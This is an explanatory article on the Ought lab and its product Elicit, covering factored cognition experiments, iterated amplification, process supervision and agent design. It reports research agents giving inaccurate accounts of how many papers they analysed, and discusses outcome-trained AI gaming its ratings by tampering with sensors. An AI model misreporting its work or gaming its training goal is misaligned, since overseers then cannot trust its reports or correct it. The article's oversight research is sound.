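# Ought and Elicit: an early attempt to make AI improve human reasoning

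## Why Ought was founded and how it became Elicit

Ought is a small American non-profit research lab that set out to make artificial intelligence useful for careful thinking. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, was previously a researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. Ought began work in 2017, and first ran experiments in which people tried to answer hard questions by splitting them into small steps. Later it built Elicit, a research assistant that searches scientific papers and pulls out their findings. In September 2023 Ought sold the technology to a new company, also called Elicit, and the lab has been nearly dormant since.

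### The argument behind the lab

Ought was founded out of a worry that AI would develop unevenly. Ought's *Our Mission*, the fullest statement of that worry, begins by explaining that machine learning (software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) works best on a well-defined task with plenty of existing data and a clear objective. In the board game Go, for example, the task is to play the game, the data are records of human games, and the objective is to win.

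So Ought expected the big gains to come in areas that resemble Go. Its list included automated trading, translation, recommendations for what to read or watch, self-driving cars, industrial robots and tools for programmers. It also included apps that model human behaviour closely enough to "help" people decide what to buy (the quotation marks are Ought's).

Unlike Go, open-ended reasoning deals with questions whose answers nobody can soon check against a result, such as a policy choice or a long-range forecast. One of Ought's examples is a person trying to work out what to do with their life. The task is unclear, because nobody knows what form the exchange between the person and the machine should take. Data are also missing, because people think mostly in their heads. A record would hold only the question and the eventual answer, and the steps between them were too complex for the algorithms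 of the time to infer. The objective is hard to measure, because people value thinking for the better plans and outcomes it leads to, and those come late and rarely. A program that learns from rewards has little information for telling which of many earlier thoughts led to a weak reward signal years later.

Ought thought machine learning could help here by finding patterns in data that bear on why some cities prosper and others fail, and that automation might free up time to think. But it doubted that this help would ever rival what the same methods would do for driving, where it expected them to eventually surpass humans. In a talk, Stuhlmüller illustrated the contrast with computer-generated faces, which had become realistic after about five years of rapid progress. He wanted similar progress on questions such as which charitable causes to support, and imagined a mechanism that could turn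 money directly into trustworthy thinking about them.

Much of this depends on current algorithms. For example, a method that learned to reason from ordinary written text would get around the shortage of recorded thought, even if nobody had set out to help people think. The problem with objectives is harder to solve, because no algorithm can make the results of a fifty-year policy arrive sooner.

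Ought thought better reasoning would help individuals, societies and humanity in the very long run. It argued that individuals make poor decisions about health, work and love partly because they can't gather and weigh the relevant information, and that experts are expensive, short of time and, for some topics, nonexistent. Societies fight over things they might settle if each side understood its own values, the other side's values and the likely effects of the proposed policies. If humanity has a vast future to shape, Ought found it hard to see how people would use it well without AI that helps them reflect on what they want. The claim about conflict is the weakest of the three. Ought granted that some conflicts may be unavoidable, and said only that it "seems plausible" that a lot of zero-sum competition could give way to collaboration.

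### Differential progress, and an objection

This is an argument for differential progress, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others so that the protective ones arrive first or stay ahead. Someone who funds vaccine research because the tools for engineering viruses are getting cheaper is reasoning the same way. The argument doesn't require stopping any technology or assuming that the faster one is bad. Ought thought most of what machine learning would bring was probably for the better, but it was concerned about the order in which technologies would arrive. If tools for acting on the world improve every year while people's ability to decide what to do with them doesn't, people become more powerful without becoming wiser. Ought asked about machine learning on its front page, "But will it make us wiser?"

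Ought described its plans for 2022 in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. It wrote that it wanted AI to help more with qualitative research, long-term forecasting, planning and decision-making than with persuasion, military robotics and keeping people engaged. It called this an advantage in "differential capabilities".

Such a plan can work only if the favoured technology doesn't advance the dangerous ones just as fast, and a commenter on the forum questioned whether reasoning tools would meet that condition. Better tools would also make companies, militaries and governments more competent, including those that care little about side effects. They might also speed up research that makes AI more capable more than research that makes it safe.

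In response to the worry about careless users, Ought said it wanted them as customers, because easy access to good reasoning would help them see consequences they would otherwise miss. To guard against less altruistic users, it said that it favoured more altruistic ones when deciding whom to work with and give access to, and that it monitored use. Ought also argued that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up AI capabilities research noticeably, it would have to be very useful for safety research too, so the harm and the benefit would grow together. They probably would, but the harm could still be larger than the benefit. Ought seems to have seen this, since it said it would tip the balance towards safety by concentrating on safety researchers, though it admitted that it was "not doing this very well today".

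The commenter was only partly persuaded, writing that important actors rarely care enough about the largest risks, even those that people can predict and plan for reasonably well, such as pandemics. The value of a reasoning tool therefore depends on why people make bad decisions. It helps a great deal if they mostly fail to see the consequences, but if they mostly don't care about the consequences, it helps them get what they already wanted.

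### Founding, money and the turn to a product

Ought started small. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a page in its database of non-profit tax filings, shows income of $118,275 for the year to February 2018 and no pay for any of the three board members. The board consisted of Stuhlmüller, the AI researcher Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Ought was legally formed slightly before its work began, in 2016 according to Siviq, a site that republishes non-profit tax filings.

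Ought's first large grant came in May 2018. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, the charitable funder recommended $525,000. Along with a separate grant from Christiano, this would let Ought hire up to three people and operate for one to three years. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. It was interested in Ought's plan to study "deliberation and amplification", meaning ways to organise the joint thinking of people and algorithms so that it stays in line with human interests even as the algorithms do more of the work.

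Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding Ought were modest. It considered the research important and neglected. It thought Stuhlmüller's plan was flexible and expected him to notice problems and adjust. It had seen what it called minor signs of a well-run organisation, including a link with the Stanford professor Noah Goodman and a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator. Christiano was also excited about the work, and Open Philanthropy trusted his judgement. His support is somewhat weaker as outside evidence because he was at the same time a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a donor to Ought and a member of Ought's board. Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers and said it would lean strongly towards renewing its support if the research looked impressive.

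It did renew, with $1,000,000 over two years in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020. By then the grant descriptions mentioned factored cognition, the idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole. Other donors followed, and the EA Forum's entry on Ought lists their contributions as of July 2022: $5 million from the Future Fund (the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX), nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

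The filing that Siviq republishes shows that Ought reversed $3.5 million of that money, a contribution it had booked the year before. The public copy withholds the donor's name. The Future Fund is the most likely donor, because it was the only one on the July 2022 list that had given that much and FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, but this is an inference. Without the reversed contribution, Ought's filings add up to about $11 million in contributions through February 2024.

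Jungwon Byun joined Ought in 2019 and first appears in its filing for the year to February 2020, as co-founder and chief operating officer. Ought stopped running experiments with human participants at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters. It helped them turn a hunch into a probability distribution, track how their beliefs changed, collaborate, and get an alert when a forecast changed. The plan was for the software to automate more and more of the forecaster's thinking, with the forecaster correcting it along the way.

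During 2021 the product changed again, into an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Ought chose researchers as users because it saw good research as a bottleneck for many kinds of progress, and because researchers already care about how someone reached a conclusion. After starting with researchers, Ought planned for Elicit to add other research tasks and eventually handle anything involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions.

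The move towards applications was consistent with what Ought had told Open Philanthropy in 2018, that it expected to become more empirical and application-driven over time. But in the forum exchange about its plans for 2022, Ought's representative wrote that a non-profit had no obligation to build a commercial success and would pursue one only so far as it served the mission.

### The spin-out of September 2023

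On 25 September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, and most of the staff moved there. As part of the arrangement, Ought received an equity stake in Elicit, which had raised $9 million.

In a sale like this, the people who run the non-profit can end up selling its assets cheaply to themselves. To guard against this, Ought left the decision to a three-person board of Evans, Christiano and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, none of whom had a conflict of interest involving the new company. Non-profit lawyers advised the board, which also had an independent valuation of the intellectual property.

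According to the tax filing, this arrangement was recent. Until May 2023 Stuhlmüller was Ought's sole member, a legal position that gave him the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. That month Ought amended its bylaws to give those powers to the board, and Cotton-Barratt joined it. In August Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as Ought's chief executive, and Stuhlmüller went on to lead the new company. So he had given up control of Ought, the seller, before the announcement. Still, Christiano and Evans had sat on his board from the start, and "independent" here means only that directors had no financial interest in Elicit, not that they had no ties to its founder.

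The board argued that a company would serve the mission better, because it could raise money and grow in a way that Ought could not, and that the deal was prudent for Ought on financial grounds alone, given the value of its stake. Outsiders can't check the financial claim, because the board disclosed neither the sale price nor the size of the stake. Ought's balance sheet for the end of February 2024 is little help, because it has no line for shares in Elicit. It lists assets of $1.96 million, nearly all of it cash.

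Ought said it expected minimal operations "for the next few years" and might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. There is no sign that Ought has resumed them. In September 2026, Ought's front page still listed the old projects as its latest updates. Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc*, a charity-rating page that draws on a fiscal 2025 filing, still lists Ought as a tax-exempt organisation, and the mission text there describes it as "currently building Elicit".

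### Elicit as a company

The $9 million was a seed round, the first substantial investment in a start-up. Elicit reported that the venture fund Fifty Years led the round and that the individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In 2025 Elicit raised $22 million in a second round, led by Spark Capital and Footwork, at a valuation of $100 million. The company said it would use the money to expand beyond academic research into decision-making for organisations generally, which is close to what Ought had hoped the product would become.

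Elicit adopted Ought's mission almost word for word but changed the reasoning behind it. Ought had worried that machines would not help much with thinking. In its mission statement, Elicit expects AI systems to reason at a superhuman level within 2 to 20 years, and says most thinking may then happen in machines. It worries about the quality of that thinking, because it is easier to train a system whose answers look good than one whose answers are well reasoned.

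Use of the product grew quickly. By Ought's count, about 1,500 people a month used Elicit in 2021. The company reported more than 200,000 researchers a month at the time of its seed round in 2023, and more than 400,000 by the 2025 round. In October 2026 Elicit claimed on its home page, *AI for Scientific Research*, to be trusted by "over 5 million researchers". This figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because it has no time period and is more likely a running total of everyone who has ever signed up or tried the product than a monthly count. The same words were already on the home page in September 2025.

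## Splitting hard questions into small steps: the method and the tests with people

Everything Ought tried depended on factored cognition, in which each worker sees only a small piece of a hard question. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, a person can look up facts, do some calculations and weigh a few considerations, but can't learn enough physics to answer a question about supersymmetry. The person could answer many more questions if they could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have only 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If every copy had 100 copies of its own, there would be 10,000 workers in the second layer and a million in the third. Ought wanted to know which tasks, if any, such a tree of workers couldn't do.

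### From a question to subquestions and back

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of estimating how many cells a particular species of frog has. The first worker asks two simpler questions, about the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells. Two other workers answer them without needing to know what the numbers are for, and the first worker divides the first volume by the second. Any worker who finds a question too hard can split it again, until the questions are easy to answer, and each answer is passed back to the worker who asked for it.

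In the version Ought presented in 2018, each worker has a workspace containing a question, and can write notes, ask subquestions or reply. The worker also has a budget to divide among the subquestions. Workers see nothing of each other's workspaces except the questions and answers that pass between them. A whole book would be too long to send with a question, so messages can contain pointers, which are references to texts that a worker opens only when needed.

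A tree like this can run any computer program, because workers can carry out the program's instructions one at a time. So when a tree fails on a problem, it's because the workers didn't find the right steps, and they have to look for those steps in short shifts too. Ought's example of a hard case was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader would have solved many simpler exercises first and picked up a feel for the subject. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to write down that feel for one another, and Stuhlmüller admitted that it wasn't entirely clear to him how.

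### Why iterated amplification depends on splitting

To train a model, people need a way to judge its work. A person can check the label on a photograph, but nobody understands the security of a huge computer network or the effects of an economic policy well enough to judge a model's work on them. To address this problem, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method trains an AI on the combined work of many limited helpers.

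The method starts with a model that answers at random. A person receives a question, asks several copies of the model subquestions, and combines their answers into one. At first the copies are useless, so the person can only answer easy questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones. The model learns to answer the harder questions directly, and the person moves on to even harder questions.

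If every question splits into two, then after *n* rounds the model approximates a tree of about 2ⁿ workers, or about a million after twenty rounds. Each round needs only one person and a few copies of the latest model, so nobody has to assemble the whole tree. This is why Ought could tolerate very slow and wasteful ways of splitting a question, as long as the final answer was good.

But the team has to be better than the model on its own. If splitting a question doesn't help, the team's answers contain nothing for the model to learn, and training stalls. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct answers.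 However, a hand-written program did the splitting. The paper states that these tests don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, which is the question Ought took on.

### People in place of models

Ought wanted to test this with language models, but in 2019 models couldn't do open-ended reasoning. GPT-2 split estimation questions the way people did only 15% of the time. So people acted as the workers, and Ought planned to replace them with models later. A person who sees one workspace for a few minutes and then leaves is a reasonable substitute for a model that reads a short text and remembers nothing afterwards. People imitate models less well in other ways, because they differ in skill, get tired and misread things.

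In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions the group answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and each person had about 90 seconds per workspace. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Stuhlmüller was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. He thought factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that the sessions had reached the really difficult part. Ought also learned to limit how much text people could read and write, because the time limit mostly made them frantic.

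In Relay, another experiment from the same months, programmers worked in sequence instead of in a tree. They tried to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, and the next player continued from the notes and code left there. Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts, about 47 hours of work in all, and the players solved four of the 40 problems they tried.

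Players solved only four of the 40 problems, but this is little evidence about whether splitting works. They spent an average of about 70 minutes in total on each problem, and a single player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five attempts. Ought also noted that some players couldn't have solved these puzzles under any arrangement, which made it hard to tell whether the relay had caused a failure. Most players were also new to the format, and it took them several tries to learn that they should aim to leave the next person in a better position. There was no proper comparison with people working alone.

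Some players opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. The longest chain had 41 players and ended without a solution, with one line of code still wrong. Things went better when somebody had left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

### Checking answers instead of producing them

In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which separate judges each check one step of an argument without seeing the other steps. It had found that answering any interesting question took an enormous tree of smaller questions. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and if experts can already give good answers, there is no need to rebuild their work from tiny pieces. Evaluation also suited machine learning better, because a judge's verdict can serve as the score that a model learns to increase.

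Stuhlmüller demonstrated the idea in 2019 with Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The judge hasn't read the article about it and sees two answers to whether it could have worked. In one, the plan failed because of fundamental problems with the approach, and in the other, because military commanders opposed it. Both sound plausible. The judge asks for an argument and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material. After more questions, the judge reaches two quotations from the article. According to one, the presenters built a small boat but doubted that an aircraft carrier would work. With these quotations, someone who knows nothing about the subject can choose correctly.

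In the experiments, one expert was honest and the other tried to trick the judge. For questions about music reviews, a judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each of those questions went to a different judge, who also had to choose between an honest answer and a malicious one, and so on. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree of questions ran for more than two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. Participants did invent strategies, but many were specific to the rules of this game. They also made careless mistakes, and one mistake could let the malicious expert win, so Ought decided to give each step to several people and pool their judgments.

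### The January 2020 experiment

Ought then tried something much smaller. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. This expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert picked out quotes from the review to rebut the argument.

Ought called these arguments claim trees and made three versions of each. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotes. Some depth-2 judges saw a subclaim and its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it would be if all the subclaims were true. Nobody saw the whole argument or the review.

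The analysis covers 49 reviews, with 24 true claims and 25 false ones, and 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates, Ought took a chosen percentile and called the step valid if that value exceeded a chosen threshold. A claim passed only if every step in its tree was valid.

This rule makes it hard for true claims to pass. Suppose a true claim has four steps, about the average at depth 2, and the judges get each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all four right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so about a third of such claims would fail. To pass 90% of them, the judges would have to be right about 97% of the time on each step. With 195 steps, as in the tree that never finished, even 99% accuracy gives only a 14% chance of no mistakes, though not every mistake would carry through to the top of the tree. To reject a false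 claim, the judges need to catch only one bad step, and a longer argument may give them more chances to do so.

Ought cared most about precision, the share of approved claims that were true. Recall is the share of true claims that were approved, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Depth and settings | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Depth 0, best settings | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
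| Depth 1, best settings | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, best settings (1st percentile, threshold 23%) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2, 25th percentile, threshold 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2, 50th percentile, threshold 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The perfect precision at depth 0 is meaningless because the method approved only two claims, and the judges were guessing without evidence. At depth 2, the method approved 11 claims, 10 of them true, and missed 14 other true claims. That is better than chance, but Ought chose the settings for each depth after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. With the other settings in the table, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy was close to chance. The best settings at depth 2 effectively rejected a claim if almost any judge strongly doubted any step. This may have worked because the judges were too trusting and,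 on average, tended to rate even false claims as more likely true than not.

The experiment also doesn't show that the extra layer helped. The results at depth 1 and depth 2 differ by a few claims, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. Ought's staff, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a small tree.

### How a claim loses its context

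One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". Judges who saw only these quotes had good reason to believe the claim. But Ebert was using "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature people in their twenties. This is clear from the rest of his review, partly because he mentions that one of them is a college graduate.

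The second expert knew all this but could reply only with up to about 200 characters of quotes, and the evidence was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. In Ought's notation, such a claim has a probability above 0.6 given the quote alone and below 0.1 given the quote and the full text. Asking more judges wouldn't help. Pooling judgments removes careless slips, but these judges would all be reasoning sensibly from the same misleading evidence.

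Ought suggested letting the second expert make claims in their own words, for example that the characters are too old for high school, but never tested this. It would probably have fixed the example, though the judges would then need a way to check the new claim, which would make the tree bigger. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), a short announcement of the results, said that larger trees and more varied evidence should improve them. In a later comment on it, Wei Dai wrote that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups. Ought ran no follow-ups with people because it had already moved on to building software.

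### Does insight need shared context?

Some critics think that no choice of task or rules would have saved the method. They argue mostly from how people work together in their jobs. Ten engineers can design a better product than one by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands a good part of the others' work. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a change to the software, and only someone who knows about both will notice. If a hundred engineers each put in a tenth of the hours, the project would probably fail, because nobody would know enough to see that the original division of the work was wrong.

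The critics accept that plenty of work can be split up well, as on an assembly line. But a plan to make AI safe by splitting problems has to work on every subproblem, and a single one that people can't split without missing something important could ruin the result.

One reply is that a person who thinks alone for a long time also works through subquestions. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in their head will often work out 10 times 17 and 2 times 17, then add 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks what her hobbies are and what she has been complaining about. If people already think this way, a tree of workers follows the same process but makes the steps visible.

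This is a good answer to anyone who says that real thinking doesn't break into steps, but it doesn't show that strangers can take those steps for one another. A person thinking alone chooses each question based on everything so far, including the ideas that led nowhere, and can change direction thousands of times. A worker with 15 minutes can change direction only a few times, and receives a written answer without the understanding behind it. The worker could ask a helper what to ask next, but finding the right question is often most of the work.

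Defenders of the method also point out that copies of one model would have no office politics, and that designers would have to work out only once how the copies should cooperate, whereas a company has to train every new employee. These are real advantages, but they don't supply the missing context.

More recent evidence suggests that whether splitting helps depends on the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, pass the ones it was unsure of to people, and combine all the answers. On the questions where the model had been least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts, 18 points for very hard exam questions and 10 points for factual questions that require a web search. It brought no gain on three sets of questions about spotting deception.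 Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The samples are small, with roughly ten to thirty questions per set, so the exact gains don't mean much. But the pattern is what the critics would expect, since deception often shows only in how the parts of a conversation fit together.

### Ought's own diagnosis

Ought came to think that its experiments had been hard to learn from because it was hard to choose what to test. In August 2022 it wrote on the EA Forum that choosing the right task had felt "about as hard as choosing the right mechanism or implementing it correctly". It could have tested factored cognition on essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and had no good way to decide between them. When an experiment failed, Ought couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler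 task would have been a fairer test. Its findings also seemed to depend so much on the task that they probably wouldn't apply to real use. By then Ought was building Elicit, and it said that having a product to deploy made it easier to judge which research was likely to be useful.

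## How Elicit put the method into software, and how well it works

In Elicit, language models do the small tasks that people did in Ought's experiments. In 2021 Ought picked out operations that researchers often repeat, such as searching, summarising and classifying. It turned each into a task for a language model and joined the tasks into a workflow for reviewing literature. Ought's experiments with people had tested whether a tree of workers could solve hard problems. Ought now also argued that working in small steps was the best way to know whether to trust an answer that nobody could test.

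### Judging steps or judging results

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), also published as *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, argues for process supervision, which means checking the steps a system takes to reach an answer as well as the answer. Developers of an outcome-based system instead train or judge it as a whole on its final results.

MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, is outcome-based. One part turns the board into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state, and a third estimates how good the position is and which move to make. Training adjusts all three together towards whatever wins games, so the part that seems to model the game might not contain anything a person would recognise, even though the design looks like one people could inspect.

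Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood each module and the plan for deploying it, even though they had not watched many similar telescopes unfold in space. Ought wanted the same kind of trust in answers to questions such as the long-term effects of a vaccine. If a forecast is divided into steps that people can check today, they can correct the steps without waiting for the result.

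Ought's other argument was that a system made of parts with narrow roles that people understand has less room to game its training goal. Developers can't write down a goal like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they train on a substitute, such as a good rating, which measures whether things seem good. Ought expected that as systems get more capable, it would eventually become easier for some to raise the rating by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work.

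Both arguments assume that important questions can be split up, which the experiments with people had not established. Process supervision also needs a judge. In Ought's example of a business adviser, the process-based version imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. A supervisor can approve a plausible step that is wrong, so a system could still learn to produce steps that only look good. But a short step is easier to check than a whole strategy.

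Ought worried that outcome-based systems would win anyway. When developers adjust all the well-understood parts of a system to raise one overall score, the score almost always improves, but the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. This had already happened in image recognition and language processing. In 2022 Ought still considered process-based systems ahead, because most software used little machine learning. A commenter on Ought's forum summary of the argument thought the comparison should include human brains, which seem to learn mostly from outcomes and are hard to inspect.

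### From a question about a trial to a question about one paragraph

One question Elicit's users ask about a medical trial is whether it used a placebo, a dummy treatment for the comparison group. A placebo makes the result more trustworthy, especially if participants couldn't tell who was getting the real treatment. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's team split this question into smaller ones.

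Elicit's existing method had two steps. A ranking model chose the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, output either an answer based on that paragraph or a statement that the paragraph didn't mention the answer. The method was right on 71% of 48 trials. All 14 mistakes were on trials that did have a placebo. In ten of them, the chosen paragraph had no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned the placebo without fully describing it, and the model didn't infer that the trial had one.

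The team replaced this with two lines of questioning. One followed the way they read a paper themselves:

1. What groups did the researchers compare?
2. What did each group receive?
3. Does any of these treatments look like a placebo?
4. If so, could the participants tell which group they were in?

The other line applied one question to each paragraph separately: "According to this paragraph, was there a placebo?" The program then combined these answers with the answer from the groups.

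Accuracy rose to 98%, but almost all of the improvement came from asking about each paragraph. Whenever the program found a likely placebo by asking about groups, it also found some chance that participants had guessed their group, so that line of questioning ended in "unclear". The developers could see this because the program kept every intermediate answer.

They also wrote a much simpler program that looked for words such as "open-label" and "placebo", and it scored 94%, so this task hardly needed all those model calls. Describing the placebo was harder, and the keyword program was right only 10% of the time, compared with 65% for the split version.

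### Finding and fixing the step that fails

Ought called its way of working iterated decomposition. A developer starts with the simplest possible split of the task, runs it on papers where the right answers are known, finds the step that caused each mistake, improves that step and runs everything again. To make the faulty steps easier to find, the team built ICE, a free tool that displays the input and output of every call to a language model.

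One example is the task of reporting how well participants stuck to their treatment. The original method got 53% right. In four out of five errors, it reported that the paper didn't mention the subject when it did, and all of these errors came from choosing the wrong paragraph. To choose paragraphs better, the developers had the language model calculate, for each one, how likely it was to reply that the answer was not mentioned, and kept every paragraph for which that reply was unlikely. This raised accuracy to 61%.

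The records then showed that when a paper described adherence as good and also gave figures, the model often left out the figures. The developers added examples of expert-written answers, and accuracy reached 70%.

| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
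| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the last row, the team applied the method it had developed on medical trials to a different field, so the improvements weren't just fitted to one kind of paper. But not all of the gain came from splitting. Expert examples, an ordinary way of improving a model's answers, account for 14 of the 31 points gained on the language-processing papers.

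As Reppert and colleagues explain, the supervisor was a human developer who checked steps to improve the program. Nobody trained the language model to reason in approved steps. The developers always had the correct answers, so the results show that visible steps make mistakes easier to find, but they don't test Ought's larger claim that supervising steps works when there is no correct answer to compare against.

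### What splitting gains and costs

Other groups found drawbacks to splitting problems into steps. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, which found that when a model had answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Having the model write out its reasoning or ask itself follow-up questions narrowed this gap. Reppert and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, who trained models on maths problems. Feedback on the steps made the steps more accurate but required more human labelling than feedback on the final answers.

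A team mostly from the AI company Anthropic tested something very close to factored cognition in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). They compared three ways for an early Claude model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The first was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In the second, the model wrote and answered subquestions in a single text. In the third, it answered each subquestion in isolation, without seeing the original question.

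The researchers tested whether the model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see if the answer changed, as it should if the model relied on that reasoning. They also added misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Accuracy change with misleading cues |
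|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Example answers only | 79.7% | n/a | −10.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6 | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7 | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in isolation | 81.8% | 33.6 | −3.6 points |

Answering subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy by about four points compared with chain of thought, but the answers depended much more on the readable reasoning. Answering the subquestions in one text kept nearly all the accuracy but did worst with misleading cues. So the isolation, rather than the splitting into subquestions, probably protected the model. Isolation hides misleading cues, but it also hides the kind of useful context that judges lacked in Ought's film-review experiment.

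### When models began to reason at length

In 2023 Ought's researchers predicted that, without better tools, outcome-based training would eventually "crush" process supervision on performance. Soon afterwards AI companies began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models that reason at length before answering. A single model could now choose its own steps and do work that had needed a hand-built chain of them. Companies often hid the model's reasoning from users.

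In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stuhlmüller said the original problem remained. He argued that because developers train models on outputs, the models produce work that looks right to someone who doesn't check. He described a recent test in which his team asked research agents, including Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. The team then asked how many papers the agents had actually analysed, and got replies that it wasn't 100.

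This is only an anecdote. Stuhlmüller gave no counts, didn't say how Elicit did, and runs a company that sells a product meant to fix the problem. The test also relied on the agents' own accounts of their work, which could be wrong too.

Around March or April 2025 Elicit began rebuilding its product to deal with this problem. The old version ran a fixed sequence: search, summarise, screen, extract, write. A modern agent is more flexible but may silently skip papers. So Elicit designed a small special-purpose programming language. The agent writes a program in it, for example to screen a set of papers and then extract data from them, and the software runs that program, calling other agents to do the reading. The agent still chooses the plan, but once the program is running, every document goes through the same steps, even when there are thousands.

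This guarantees only that the steps happen. A model can still misread document 9,999, and a badly worded criterion will cause the same mistake in every document. The design may not set Elicit apart for long. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that no other model could make this guarantee, but Stuhlmüller said in the same interview that he thought Anthropic had recently launched a feature with similar properties.

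### Making answers easier to check

Elicit now describes its technical goal as turning tasks that are hard to verify, because no quick and reliable test shows whether they were done well, into tasks that are easier to verify. The reason, according to *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an Elicit investor update, is that models are still improving fastest where such a test is available, as Ought had expected in 2017. Elicit didn't think this would change soon.

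An agent that finds a published paper refuting a claim can show the reader that paper. But if the agent answers that no such paper exists, the reader has to know that the search would have found one if it did. For cases like this, Elicit has its agents write an explicit "research program", which extends the procedure of a systematic review to other questions and lets the reader check how the agent arrived at its answer.

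Records of what an agent opened are useful in the same way. If the agent never opened a paper's methods section, it has no basis for judging the methods, however convincing its explanation sounds. Elicit also traces claims back to their sources and breaks complicated answers into parts that it can check separately.

Consistency checks deal with a different weakness, which is that a model can overlook relevant information until a user mentions it. Stuhlmüller described asking a model how likely a clinical trial is to fail and getting an answer such as 30%. If the user then mentions how often trials fail on average, the model changes its estimate, whereas an expert would usually reply that they had already considered it. One check is to break the question down in several ways and see whether the answers agree. Another is to change an assumption and see how far the conclusion moves.

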